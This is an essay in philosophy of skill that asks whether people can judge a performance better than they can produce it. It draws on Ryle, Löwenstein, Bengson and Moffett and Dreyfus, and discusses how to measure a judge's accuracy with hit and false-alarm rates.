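# Whether one can judge a skilled performance better than one can produce it

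## What it means to judge a skill better than one can perform it

A cook may be able to tell an excellent sauce from a merely good one but make only good ones. She correctly notices that a colleague's hollandaise is lighter than hers and that the lemon does not overpower the butter, yet she goes on making her own as she always has. Philosophers who write about skill disagree over whether her ability to judge sauces is really separate from her ability to make them, and whether it makes sense to call her better at one than the other. The question matters for coaches, examiners, editors and competition juries, who often judge work they could not do themselves, and more recently for language models that grade answers.

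### Know-how, norms and two competences

A person who knows how to do something has know-how. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) introduces the term with the examples of dancing the tango, solving a certain equation and riding a bike. Philosophers contrast know-how with knowing that something is the case, for example that hollandaise contains egg yolk. Some of them use "skill" more narrowly. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, reserves the word for abilities that people actively learn and that typically show in controlled actions, which excludes digestion, instinct and habit. On this usage, plenty of mediocre painters know how to paint without being skilled at it. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, treats "know-how", "skill" and "competence" as synonyms. This section doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because both writers accept that people can be more or less advanced in what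 they know how to do, and the cook's case depends on that difference.

The norms of an activity are the standards that determine whether a performance of it is correct, good or successful. Löwenstein identifies each activity by its norms, weighted by their importance. For example, onlookers can watch a swimmer as someone swimming, swimming the breaststroke or swimming a race. The standards change with the description, so she may swim very well but race badly. These norms need not be moral. Whether people find a policewoman's shot wicked or heroic, an instructor can still ask how quick and efficient it was as marksmanship. Some norms depend on how the world is, as in hunting and foraging, while others depend on what people have come to expect, as in dressing for an occasion.

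Generative competence is the ability to perform an activity well by its norms. Evaluative competence is the ability to tell how well performances of the activity meet those norms. Since both are abilities, a single success does not establish either. Löwenstein borrows a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley in which Shelley throws together whatever she finds in the kitchen cupboard. It happens to hold flour, sugar, butter and eggs, so she makes a passable cake without knowing how to make one. Similarly, picking the better of two sauces once does not establish that a taster can judge sauces well.

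Having an ability also means being able to do something well only under roughly normal conditions. An archer who misses in a strong wind may still be a fine archer, and a taster who errs with a heavy cold may still be a fine taster. This is easy to forget when comparing how well one person judges and performs. A cook who makes her own sauces in the dinner rush and judges other people's at leisure will look like a better judge than maker, but the difference may be due entirely to the conditions.

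Judging also has norms of its own. Löwenstein points out that the norms of football only partly determine how good an assessment of a match is, which also depends on factors such as how much time and information the assessor had. So a person can know the standards of football thoroughly and still assess matches poorly, for example because they rush or have a poor view.

### Satisfying a standard and applying it

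The modern discussion starts from *The Concept of Mind*, in which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) asked what people mean when they say that somebody knows how to fish, argue or make jokes. They mean partly that the person tends to do these things well. Ryle thought they must mean more, because a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. He wrote, "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." Someone who applies criteria is ready to notice and correct slips, repeat and improve on what worked, and learn from what others do. A cook who tastes a sauce, hesitates and adds a few drops of lemon is applying a criterion, while a machine that dispenses an identical sauce at every push of a button only satisfies one.

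Fridland and Pavese, in *Introduction to the Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Skill and Expertise*, report a reading of Ryle on which skill depends on a critical capacity for self-regulation and continued improvement. But self-correction alone is not enough for skill. The body has several mechanisms that correct faults in digestion, yet nobody knows how to digest, as Löwenstein observes in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*. These mechanisms do not depend on anyone's understanding of what good digestion requires.

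Ryle thought that a performer applies criteria in the way he acts, by taking care and watching for mistakes, and need not first consult a rule and then act on it. On the view he was attacking, a chef would have to recite his recipes to himself before he could cook by them. But a person can also consider a recipe sensibly or stupidly, so if every sensible act needed an earlier sensible act of considering, nobody could ever begin.

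The condition brings some judging into the performance, and it also raises the question of whether judging alone counts as exercising know-how. Ryle describes a boy who has picked up chess by watching. He may be unable to state any of the rules, but he shows that he knows how to play by making permitted moves, avoiding forbidden ones and protesting when his opponent makes one. Pavese takes Ryle to hold that a chess player can exercise know-how by recognising the right move without making it. Löwenstein disagrees because he thinks recognising the move shows an understanding of chess, but only playing chess exercises the know-how to play. If know-how is what Pavese takes Ryle to mean, anyone who can recognise good moves has some of the know-how of chess by definition, and nothing remains to investigate. Using separate terms for generative and evaluative competence avoids settling the matter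 by definition. Ryle also made the stronger claim that a critic must have some of the skill he judges, which is a substantive thesis and needs an argument.

Philosophers since Ryle have divided over what know-how is. Intellectualists hold that it is a state of the intellect, usually knowledge of facts. In the version set out in Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II*, a man who knows how to swim knows a true answer to the question "How could I swim?" Anti-intellectualists, whose champion was Ryle, hold that people know how to do things in virtue of some ability and not, as Carter and Czarnecki's *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis* puts it, in virtue of attitudes to propositions. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) credits a 2001 intellectualist paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson with starting the present debate.

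The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses cases that are difficult for intellectualists and for anti-intellectualists. In one, a swimming teacher points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes this but still doesn't know how to swim. Many intellectualists answer that the pupil must know the fact in a distinctively practical way, a notion their critics find obscure. The difficult case for anti-intellectualists is a pianist who has lost her arms in an accident but still seems to know how to play. They reply that she keeps the general ability and lacks only the means to use it. Löwenstein takes a middle position, that know-how requires both ability and understanding.

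An intellectualist may say that the cook knows how to make an excellent hollandaise but cannot make one, much as Stanley and Williamson say that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt he cannot do. An anti-intellectualist will deny that she knows how. The two can still agree on which sauces she can make and which she can tell apart, so it is better to ask about her abilities than about her know-how.

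### Liking, predicting, teaching and explaining

Assessing a sauce differs from enjoying it. Someone may love the lumpy gravy of his childhood while knowing that it is badly made, or find a faultless hollandaise too rich to finish. He can be wrong about how well the gravy meets the standards of gravy-making, but he can hardly be wrong to like it. The difference matters in practice because a rating from one to ten may record either assessment or enjoyment, depending on how the rater understood the question.

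Predicting an outcome is also a distinct ability. A bettor can forecast the winner of a diving competition from past results without having watched a dive, and an excellent judge of diving may forecast badly because the jury favours certain divers. Similarly, a diner who notices that the good sauces always arrive in blue bowls can choose correctly without judging the sauce, as long as the kitchen keeps using the bowls that way. A record of correct calls is therefore some evidence of evaluative competence but not proof of it, much as good timekeeping does not prove intelligence in Ryle's example of the clock.

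Teaching requires more than assessing. In an earlier essay, which Löwenstein quotes, Ryle wrote that giving good advice on how to behave takes three techniques that behaving well does not supply: the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Löwenstein adds that a competent teacher must be able to assess, since teaching a somersault involves seeing what is wrong with the pupil's attempt. But a person who sees at once that the somersault was poor may have no idea how to help the pupil improve it.

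A judge also doesn't have to be able to explain the verdict. Ryle's example is a well-trained sailor boy who can tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them correctly or clumsily, but who probably could not describe how to tie them. Similarly, a wit can detect a bad joke but has no recipe for a good one. The ability to state standards well is also a poor guide to skill. Ryle remembered literary critics who had laid down admirable rules of style in terrible prose, and others who had used brilliant English to state the silliest theories of good writing. One might add that a critic with admirable rules could still misjudge a particular poem, because stating a standard and seeing whether a piece of work meets it are different tasks.

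### Four ways for judging to exceed performing

People who say that someone judges a skill better than she performs it may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

People who say that someone judges a skill better than she performs it may mean that she can judge it but can't perform it at all. The philosopher Ellen Fridland, whom Löwenstein quotes, gives the example of the gymnastics coach Béla Károlyi, who she says never knew how to perform the beam moves he taught to champions. Whether such a claim is true depends on where one draws the line for having an ability at all. It also matters why the person can't perform. A retired gymnast who judges somersaults as well as ever but can no longer do one fits the claim, but her case reveals little about whether she could have learned to judge them without ever doing them.

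Or they may mean that she can recognise work above her own best, which is the cook's situation. This compares the highest level she can produce with the highest level at which she can still tell better from worse. To test this fairly, one could give her pairs of sauces, all better than any she has made, and see whether she picks the better one more often than chance. She could pass without being an outstanding taster. Passing would not refute Ryle, because he required a critic to have some competence in the activity but allowed that appreciating a performance takes less competence than executing one.

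A person may also judge a skill more reliably than they perform it. Suppose a cook's hollandaise curdles one time in three, but nobody makes a better one when it works. He never mistakes a curdled sauce for a sound one. His judgments are therefore more reliable than his cooking, even though there is no hollandaise better than his best for him to recognise.

Finally, the claim may be that someone ranks higher among judges than among performers. Ryle's boxer who is a "Hamlet of the ring", an inferior fighter though perhaps a brilliant critic, would fit this description. Among a hundred cooks, someone might rank sixtieth at making sauces and tenth at judging them. Comparing ranks requires no common unit for sauces and verdicts. But if the same hundred people take part in both rankings, the places add up to the same total, so whenever one person ranks higher as a judge than as a performer, somebody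 else must rank lower. People in general therefore cannot judge better than they perform in this sense, though it could well be true that nearly everyone can recognise work above their own best.

People can also rank higher as judges than as performers for statistical reasons, without any special gift for judging. Suppose that scores for cooking and for tasting both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, so that good cooks tend to be good tasters, but with many exceptions. A cook one standard deviation below average at cooking outranks about 16% of her colleagues. Her expected tasting score is only half a standard deviation below average, which outranks about 31%. Wherever the two abilities are imperfectly correlated, weak performers will tend to rank higher as judges than as performers, and strong performers will tend to rank lower.

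### Why raw percentages mislead

Reliability looks like the easiest of the four claims to test, but comparing the percentage of correct verdicts with the percentage of successful performances is misleading, because guessing succeeds much more often in one task than in the other. Suppose the answers to a set of arithmetic problems are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows no arithmetic and guesses the answers will solve about one problem in a thousand. If the same person marks other people's solutions right or wrong by flipping a coin, half of those verdicts will be correct on average. This person scores 50% at judging and 0.1% at producing but can do neither. Similarly, if a pupil marks 60% of solutions correctly and solves 40% of the problems, that doesn't prove judging is easier, because she is 10 points above chance as a marker and almost 40 points above chance as a solver.

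The proportion of good to bad work also distorts the count of correct judgments. Suppose a kitchen sends out 100 sauces, 90 of them good. A taster who approves everything is right 90% of the time without distinguishing good sauces from bad. A careful taster who accepts 72 of the 90 good sauces and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones is right only 80% of the time.

Using two figures solves this problem. The hit rate is the share of good performances that a judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad performances that the judge accepts. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate measures how closely the verdicts follow the quality of the work. The careful taster scores 0.6 (80% minus 20%), and the colleague who approves everything scores 0 (100% minus 100%).

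| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Has some discernment | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Has some discernment and is strict | 45% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A judge who guesses now scores zero, however often they approve a sauce, and the share of good sauces in the batch no longer affects the score. But two judges with the same score can still make very different mistakes. Of the two who score 0.4, one rejects more than half of the good sauces and approves hardly any bad ones. Which judge is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

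Even this measure does not put judging and producing on one scale, because it depends on which bad work the judge sees. Suppose the taster with rates of 70% and 30% has been judging sauces with subtle faults, and someone replaces those sauces with burnt ones. Her false-alarm rate might fall to 2%, which would raise the difference from 0.4 to 0.68, though her own cooking has not changed. Her success rate as a maker also depends on the standard used. If the standard rises from good to excellent, she may go from succeeding nine times in ten to never succeeding, while her verdicts may remain about as accurate as they were. A score of 0.4 for judging therefore cannot be compared with a success rate of 40% for making. Anyone who claims that a person judges more reliably than she performs has to say which work she judged, which tasks she attempted and what counted as success in each, because different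 choices may well reverse the comparison.

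## Ryle's claim that a judge must have some of the skill

Comparing how well someone judges a skill with how well she performs it only makes sense if these are two separate abilities. Ryle thought they were one ability used in two ways. He held that a critic of embroidery must know how to sew, and that someone who lacks a skill entirely cannot appraise examples of it. If he was right, a diving coach with no ability to dive could not tell a good dive from a bad one.

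### The argument

Ryle came to the claim by asking what it takes to understand what somebody else is doing. A person who cannot play chess can watch a game and see the moves as clearly as a chess player does, but he cannot tell which are clever and which are stupid. Ryle concluded that the chess player can follow the game because he can play, and that studying psychology would help the other spectator no more than studying chemistry. He was arguing against philosophers who thought of the mind as a private inner stage. They held that the chess player infers from the moves what the other player is thinking, as one might infer from a railway signal that somebody has pulled a lever in the signal box. Ryle replied that people can visit signal boxes and check, but on this theory nobody can visit another mind, so nobody could have found out which moves go with which thoughts. Yet chess players follow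 each other's games every day.

The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A spectator who judges a performance applies the same criteria that the performer applies in carrying it out.
2. Applying those criteria is an exercise of know-how, whether one applies them to one's own acts or to someone else's.
3. So anyone who can appraise performances of a certain kind has some of the know-how for performances of that kind.

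Ryle argues that a performer and a competent spectator use the same criteria, since both watch for mistakes and learn as they go along. The spectator, however, only has to find what the performer has to invent.

The claim that judging uses the performer's know-how rests on Ryle's view that a skill, unlike a reflex, can be exercised in many ways. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch, a simple knot for fastening a rope to a post, can also imagine tying one, teach a pupil, work out which step went wrong in a failed knot, or predict the result of a slip he has just noticed. Most of this requires no string, but Ryle counts all of it as using knowledge of the knot. Ryle also treats judging as a sign that somebody has a skill. When a drunkard playing chess happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan, the spectators attribute it to luck, partly because he would not have applauded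 the same move by another player.

Ryle claims that the ability to judge a skill partly consists in having some of that skill, a relation called constitutive dependence. This is much stronger than the claim that people usually learn to judge by practising, which could be true despite a few exceptions. Ryle would be wrong about what judging is if somebody could judge a skill while having none of it, even if no such person had ever lived.

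Ryle concedes that appreciating a performance takes less competence than executing it. It does not take a genius to recognise one, he says, and a good drama critic may be an indifferent actor or playwright. If understanding a performance required complete ability, pupils could not follow lessons in skills they had yet to master. Ryle thought that people can have part of a skill, whereas they either know a fact, such as that Sussex is an English county, or do not. An ordinary chess player can therefore follow some of a champion's tactics. After much study he may understand completely how the champion played a particular match, though he will never read the moves as quickly or surely as the champion makes them.

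### From shared criteria to a shared skill

The argument has a gap because Ryle's list of what one can do with a knowledge of the clove hitch describes someone who already knows how to tie it. Even if everyone who can tie the knot can also criticise other people's knots, it doesn't follow that everyone who can criticise knots can tie one. Similarly, anyone who can drive can tell the brake from the accelerator, but a passenger who can do so may not be able to drive.

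The fact that judges and performers share criteria does not show that judges have some of the performers' skill. A tailor and his customer may agree on how a jacket should sit at the shoulders, and both may notice at once that this one pulls, but only the tailor can cut one that doesn't. The difference between judging and performing is harder to see in chess, because moving a piece takes no skill, so someone who can see the best move can nearly always make it. Embroidery is a harder case for Ryle, since a person may see perfectly well what her fingers should do and still be unable to do it.

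Ryle also leaves unclear how much skill a judge needs. He asks for some competence in performances of the same kind, and says that a critic of prose must at least know how to write. If writing a shopping list counts as the same kind of performance as writing a novel, almost every literate adult qualifies. If only writing literary prose counts, the requirement excludes many readers who seem to judge novels well.

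His remark about jokes raises another difficulty. He says that one needs the special sense of humour of which someone's jokes are exercises in order to see those jokes. But most people who laugh in the right places could not have written any of the jokes. One could reply that laughing in the right places is a small part of the comedian's skill. In that case everyone who can judge jokes has some of the skill by definition, and the claim no longer implies anything about whether they can be funny. The version worth testing is that a judge must have some generative competence, meaning some ability to perform, however slight.

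### A safe, a salchow and some instructors

Since Ryle, philosophers have described many people who seem to know how to do things that they cannot do, mostly as counterexamples to the anti-intellectualist view that equates know-how with ability. Snowdon attributes this view to Ryle in the 2003 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that the usual framing of the debate misreads Ryle, who was mainly interested in explaining action. Whether or not Ryle held that view, a case that refutes it may not refute his claim that a judge must have some of the skill. To test that claim, we need to know whether the person can judge the performance and whether she has any of the skill.

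Snowdon imagines that he is in New Zealand when friends ring to ask whether he knows how to open his safe in England. He says yes and tells them how. Yet he could not open it himself for at least thirty-six hours, and he has drunk so much beer that his hands are too shaky to open any safe. He uses the case to argue that whether he knows how does not depend on his own capacities. Löwenstein answers that Snowdon has the ability all along and lacks only the opportunity to use it. That seems right, and it means the case does not count against Ryle's claim about judges. If Snowdon could tell over the phone that his friends were turning the dial the wrong way, he would be a judge who has the skill.

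Stanley and Williamson introduced the ski instructor who cannot do her own stunt to make the same point as Snowdon, but they do not discuss how well she judges. Shieber's version, in *What our Rylean Ancestors Knew*, does concern judging. Steve, a ski instructor, can reliably pick out the way of skiing a course that will produce a record time, but he cannot ski that fast himself. Shieber uses him to separate being acquainted with a way of doing something from being able to do it. But Steve can ski, and Shieber even supposes that his judgment comes partly from what he feels when he skis on different kinds of snow. Ryle could therefore accept Steve as a judge who has a lesser degree of the skill.

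Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, argue that know-how requires the corresponding ability for some activities but not for others. They hold that world-class skaters know how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five complete turns in the air, even though no skater had ever landed one as far as Bengson and Moffett knew. By contrast, they hold that someone who could never get a sum right would not know how to add.

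One of their arguments has more bearing on judging than they point out. A skater who wants to learn a jump has to practise it, and they ask what she would be practising if she did not already know how to do it. Whether or not this counts as know-how, she needs some idea of what a successful jump would be, and unless a coach tells her every time, she has to notice when her attempts fall short of it. So a learner can normally judge a jump somewhat better than she can perform it. Ryle can accept this as long as she already has some of the skill, as a skater who can do a triple salchow presumably does.

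The jump is a bigger problem for a strict reading of Ryle. If a skater landed a quintuple salchow, experienced judges could presumably count the turns and see whether the landing was clean, although none of them had done one. If the judges have done easier jumps, Ryle could reply that this is enough. But that reply treats a double salchow as a modest performance of the same kind rather than a different jump, and his requirement becomes easier to meet the more broadly he defines the kind.

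Bengson and Moffett (2011) expanded the example of the ski instructor, and Barker (2024) examines their version in *Knowing How and Being Able*. Pat has taught ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have won medals in international competitions, but he has never been able to do the stunts. Albert is a scientist who does not ski but has worked out which muscles a skier has to contract. Bengson and Moffett added Albert to answer the objection that an instructor knows only how one does the stunts, as anybody might from a book, and not how to do them. They argue that both men know how one does the stunts, but Pat grasps them in a way that Albert does not, so Pat must know how to do them without being able to. Barker is not persuaded. People may credit Pat with know-how because he seems more likely to succeed if he tried, which would tie know-how to ability again, or because they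 confuse knowing how to do the stunts with knowing how to teach them.

Pat is not a counterexample to Ryle's claim about judges, since Bengson and Moffett describe him as an accomplished skier. Albert would be a better candidate if he could stand beside the slope and see that a skier had taken off too late, because he would then be judging a skill he lacks entirely. But Bengson and Moffett do not say that he can do this, and his scientific knowledge does not guarantee it. A person may know which muscles should contract and still fail to notice that they contracted too late when a skier is moving at full speed.

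Fridland's example of the gymnastics coach Béla Károlyi comes closer to what an opponent of Ryle needs. Károlyi knew the rules for the moves he taught and could express them in a way that his gymnasts could use, but Fridland insists that he was not a former gymnast who had grown too old or heavy to do the moves himself. She concludes that he knew about how to do them but did not know how to do them. Her point is that someone can know the rules of a skill, and even pass them on successfully, without having the skill.

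### Löwenstein's objection

Löwenstein uses cases of this kind against Ryle. A competent teacher has to be able to assess what pupils do. If that ability were enough for having the skill, every competent teacher would have the skill, "necessarily – and miraculously". Some don't, so it is not enough. Löwenstein grants that teachers who cannot do what they teach have usually lost the skill, so he imagines a clearer case, an expert in sports science, motivation and teaching who specialises in the somersault. She could teach it almost perfectly without ever having learned to do one.

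Löwenstein also accuses Ryle of contradicting his own view. In a 1945 essay, Ryle wrote that a man might sometimes give good advice without knowing how to behave. If this man can tell good behaviour from bad, he is a judge without the skill. The charge is not quite conclusive. An adviser could pass on sound maxims he had learned by heart without being able to see whether anybody was following them. Someone who doesn't know how to behave may also behave passably now and then, which might be all the competence Ryle asks of a critic. But Löwenstein finds it implausible that a judge needs any of the skill, so he thinks the concession about degrees cannot rescue Ryle in general.

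Löwenstein also responds to the claim that judges and performers share their criteria. He argues that judging has norms of its own, as he said of football, so judging somersaults is a different activity from doing them, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other. This alone does not refute Ryle, who could accept that judging has extra norms and still insist that nobody can apply the shared ones without some of the performer's skill. Löwenstein needs his example of the teachers to rule that out.

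He thinks Ryle's claim may still hold for some activities, including philosophy, where Ryle used the example of a commentator on Plato.

### Lesser skill, former skill and parts of a skill

A defender of Ryle can reply that most coaches have some of the skill they teach. Pat skis, and someone who teaches the hardest somersaults can often do the simpler ones. Ryle requires only some competence, so such coaches are not counterexamples to his claim. This reply applies to most of the instructors in the literature.

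Other coaches used to have the skill. In *Against intellectualism*, an attack on Stanley and Williamson, Noë (2005) replies that if the ski instructor did the jumps for years and is now too old or too badly injured to continue, she still has the ability. He says that her body prevents her from using it, much as the lack of a piano would prevent a pianist from playing. He takes the same view of the pianist who has lost her arms, but thinks it becomes less plausible over the years that she has kept the ability, because the brain reorganises itself after an amputation in ways that may destroy the basis of the skill. He adds that it is irrelevant to this question whether she is still an expert judge of playing.

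If Noë is right that a pianist can lose the ability to play and remain an expert judge, then she does not need the ability in order to judge, and appealing to her former skill does not defend Ryle's claim. Her years of playing may well explain how she came to judge so well, but if judging constitutively depends on the skill, she must have some of it while she is judging.

A coach may also have parts of a skill. Someone who cannot do a somersault on the beam may be able to stand correctly on it, swing the arms at the right moment or land from a low box. Ryle allows for this reply when he says that people can partly know how to do something. The reply is fair as long as the coach can perform those parts. But a defender of Ryle might also count the coach's ability to notice that the gymnast's hips dropped too early as part of the skill. Ryle's claim that a judge must have some of the skill would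 then be true by definition, although his argument was supposed to prove it.

To answer these replies, a coach who had never performed would also have to lack any lesser version of the skill and any part of it, which is hard to establish about a real person. Fridland's example concerns the moves that Károlyi taught, so he may still have been able to do a cartwheel. A coach's success doesn't prove that he judges well, either. He might pick talented children, drive them hard and leave the fine corrections to an assistant with a better eye. Löwenstein's premise that competent teachers can assess would then be true of the pair, but not of the coach alone.

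However, the objection doesn't need a real coach, because Ryle's claim is about what judging consists in, and one possible judge with none of the skill would refute it. Suppose a woman has been paralysed from the neck down since birth and has watched gymnastics with an experienced coach nearly every day since childhood. When the coach shows her a hundred new somersaults on video, she accepts most of the good ones, rejects most of the bad ones and names the moment at which each bad one went wrong. She never had an ability that an injury now blocks, and she has never done an easier somersault or any part of one.

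A defender of Ryle could say that nobody like her would ever learn to judge so well. That may be true, but it is a prediction about learning, which one could test by measuring the hit rates and false-alarm rates of people in her position. To save the constitutive claim, the defender would have to say that she was not really judging the somersaults even though she saw what was wrong with them. There seems to be little reason to agree with that unless one already accepts Ryle's conclusion.

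### Two senses of "knows how"

Much of the dispute about coaches concerns whether they "know how" to do what they teach. Stanley and Williamson say the ski instructor does. That fits the intellectualism Stanley (2011) defends in *Know How*, since an instructor can know many facts about a stunt she can't do. Noë says she may know how one does the jumps without knowing how to do them. According to Löwenstein, she understands the stunt but is not competent at it.

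Noë predicted that most English speakers would not say that the instructor knows how to do the jumps but is unable to do them, though he thought the answer would depend on how her story was told. Bengson, Moffett and Wright tested this in 2009. According to Barker, they presented Pat's case to 190 people, and 81% judged both that he knows how to perform the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

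The survey is good evidence of how people talk about Pat, but it doesn't show whether they use "knows how to" in only one sense. Löwenstein argues that the phrase has two related senses. It can mean that someone is competent at an activity, or only that they understand what it takes to do it well. If so, people who say that Pat knows how to do the stunts may mean that he understands them. They would not be contradicting someone who says he doesn't, meaning that he isn't competent at them.

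Bengson and Moffett deny that the phrase "knows how to" is ambiguous. One of their tests uses a single verb with two phrases. "Irina drove her trainer crazy and her mother to the airport" sounds like a joke because "drove" changes its meaning halfway through, but "Irina knows how to do a quintuple salchow and elementary addition" doesn't sound like one. Löwenstein replies that the test is unreliable for words with closely related meanings. One can say that a book is a classic and also overdue at the library without sounding like one is joking, even though "book" refers first to a text and then to a physical copy. He thinks "knows how to" also has closely related meanings, because understanding an activity is part of being competent at it.

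Barker finds a similar distinction in Stanley and Williamson's account. They noted that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" can mean that she knows how she ought to ride one, how one ought to, how she could, or how one could. They built their theory on "how she could". But Barker argues that it sounds true to say the ski instructor knows how to do the stunt because he knows how one could do it. She concludes that know-how requires ability in the sense that matters to the debate, and that intellectualists should accept this too.

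If the phrase has two senses, that would also explain why Ryle's argument seems stronger than it is. Few would dispute that a judge who applies the performer's criteria draws on an understanding of the activity, and so must have some know-how in the sense of understanding. But Ryle concludes that she must have some competence in performing, which requires the sense of know-how that includes ability. His argument doesn't show that judging exercises know-how in that sense. Bengson and Moffett accept his insight that know-how and understanding are connected but reject the view that understanding is competent performance.

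The parties disagree much more about the phrase "know how" than about whether people can judge what they cannot do. Stanley, Williamson, Bengson and Moffett all credit instructors with know-how for stunts they cannot perform, and Pat could hardly have coached medal winners for years without seeing their faults. Löwenstein denies that such a teacher knows how to do the stunts but holds that a competent one can assess them.

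## Whether a performer must be able to judge

Löwenstein denies that a judge needs the performer's skill, so if he is right, some coaches may be able to judge what they cannot do. But he also holds that nobody knows how to do something unless they can tell, at least roughly, when somebody does it well. On this view, a sailor who knows how to tie a knot must be able to tell a good one from a bad one, whoever tied it.

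### Understanding as the ability to assess

Like Ryle, Löwenstein thinks that know-how requires more than reliable success. Newborn babies hold their breath under water and make rough swimming movements by reflex. Even if this counts as swimming, they do not know how to swim, because their movements, unlike an adult's, do not depend on any understanding of swimming. Löwenstein therefore takes know-how to be a reliable ability to meet the norms of an activity, guided by an understanding of those norms.

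He then argues that understanding an activity is the same as being able to assess performances of it, because this best explains four facts. Know-how requires both understanding and the ability to assess. Understanding comes in degrees, and so does skill at assessing. Understanding computer programming requires knowing some truths about it, such as that a certain line will fix a certain fault, and people reach such truths by assessing programs. A person can understand chess despite having some false beliefs about it, just as a good judge of chess sometimes misjudges a move.

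Löwenstein supports the first of these facts with Ryle's point that performers and spectators apply the same criteria. Ryle's sailor boy probably could not describe his knots, but he can still assess them by nodding at one and shaking his head at another. If he couldn't do even that, there would be little reason to say that he understood knots.

Löwenstein admits that an inference to the best explanation is not a proof, and that the point about degrees would apply to almost any skill. A rival explanation is that understanding might enable a person to assess, much as good eyesight enables a person to read small print, in which case the two would vary together without being the same thing. Some people can also tell correct answers from incorrect ones without much understanding. A child who has memorized the multiplication table will reject "seven eights are fifty-four", though she may not understand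 multiplication. Löwenstein could fairly reply that the child can only check recitations of the table and could not check an answer to seventeen times twenty-three.

But performers may need to be able to judge even if understanding and assessing are different. They would need to if performing an activity requires understanding it and nobody can understand it without being able to assess it.

### How judging guides a performance

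Löwenstein holds that a tendency to correct mistakes is not enough, since digestion also corrects its own faults, but without understanding them. The sailor's understanding affects how he ties knots. He undoes a knot because he sees that the rope crosses on the wrong side.

Löwenstein thinks that such assessments can guide a performance before, during or after it. A climber may compare two holds before she moves, or shift her weight when she feels a foot slipping. Back on the ground, she may realise that she always grips too hard and train herself out of it. People control acts that are too quick or automatic for thought by assessing them afterwards. Löwenstein allows that people who talk coherently in their sleep are using their know-how, since they learned the language while awake. But a sleeper who mispronounces a Spanish word cannot notice the mistake and try to do better next time.

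A performer must also recognise the performance as her own. Suppose a hidden camera films a tennis player and shows her on a screen beside the court. She may see that the woman on the screen is dropping her elbow, but she will not lift her own until she realises that she is watching herself.

The assessment can come from someone else, as when a gymnast takes her coach's word that her hips dropped too early. Löwenstein also considers a performer who judges nothing and just follows an instructor's commands. He is inclined to say that this person lacks know-how, because success depends on the luck of receiving the right commands, but he finds the case too unclear to be sure. The appeal to luck is weak if the instructor is reliable and always present. It might be better to say that the performer and instructor have the skill together.

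### Who assesses the assessor

Löwenstein's account seems to lead to an infinite regress. People can assess knots well or badly, so assessing knots is a skill. On his account, that skill requires an understanding of how to assess knots, which is an ability to assess assessments of knots. This ability is a skill too, so it requires an ability to assess assessments of assessments, and so on. The sailor would need infinitely many abilities to tie one knot. This is awkward for Löwenstein as a follower of Ryle, who used a similar regress to argue against the view that a cook must consider a recipe before every sensible act.

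Löwenstein answers that all of these are the same ability. If the sailor can see that a knot is sound and a shipmate calls it sound, the sailor needs no further skill to tell that the shipmate is right. Löwenstein argues from a principle he takes to be true by the meaning of the words: a knot is sound if and only if "this knot is sound" is an accurate assessment of it. Anyone who can judge knots can therefore judge verdicts about knots, including their own.

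Löwenstein argues that if the sailor calls a knot sound, he will also call that verdict accurate, so it is unclear how checking his verdicts could guide him. Löwenstein answers that the sailor need not make both judgments at once. He can look again when he has more time or new evidence, or after a teacher has commented, and change his mind.

This does stop the regress. In his argument against intellectualism, Löwenstein objects to theories that require a person to perform infinitely many acts to perform one. The sailor doesn't have to check every verdict and then check each check. He only has to be able to look again when something seems wrong, and he can do that with the ability he already has.

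But the principle does not show that he can find his own mistakes. A sailor who cannot see a certain fault in a knot will probably miss it when he looks again and conclude that he was right the first time.

Assessing well also takes more than accuracy. A football supporter who caught only a glimpse of a goal may say correctly that it was offside. A friend who knows football can confirm the verdict without realising how little the supporter saw. Telling whether a verdict was well founded probably takes some knowledge of how people misjudge things, which a good judge of football may lack. So assessing assessments is partly a separate skill after all. This does not bring the regress back, because nobody needs that extra skill to play football or tie knots.

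### Experts who follow no rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts do not follow rules. Their evidence comes mainly from how people acquire skills. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages, using drivers as an example. A novice shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner listens for an engine that is racing or straining. A competent driver leaving a motorway considers the speed and the road surface, decides that he is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake. A proficient driver feels at once that he is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. The expert slows down appropriately without comparing alternatives. Excellent chess players can likewise play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality, which leaves almost no time for analysis.

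Dreyfus also discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to think about the mechanics of his throw. Knoblauch could still field hard balls that gave him no time to think, but he often threw wildly after easy ones. Dreyfus concluded that thought is the enemy of expertise. Löwenstein replies that the case shows only that conscious reflection can disturb a fast, automatic skill. An understanding of the norms may still guide such a skill, because the player acquired the skill by noticing and correcting his mistakes. Löwenstein adds that reflection is not always harmful, and cites the philosopher Barbara Montero's work on professional ballet dancers, who think about what they are doing while they dance.

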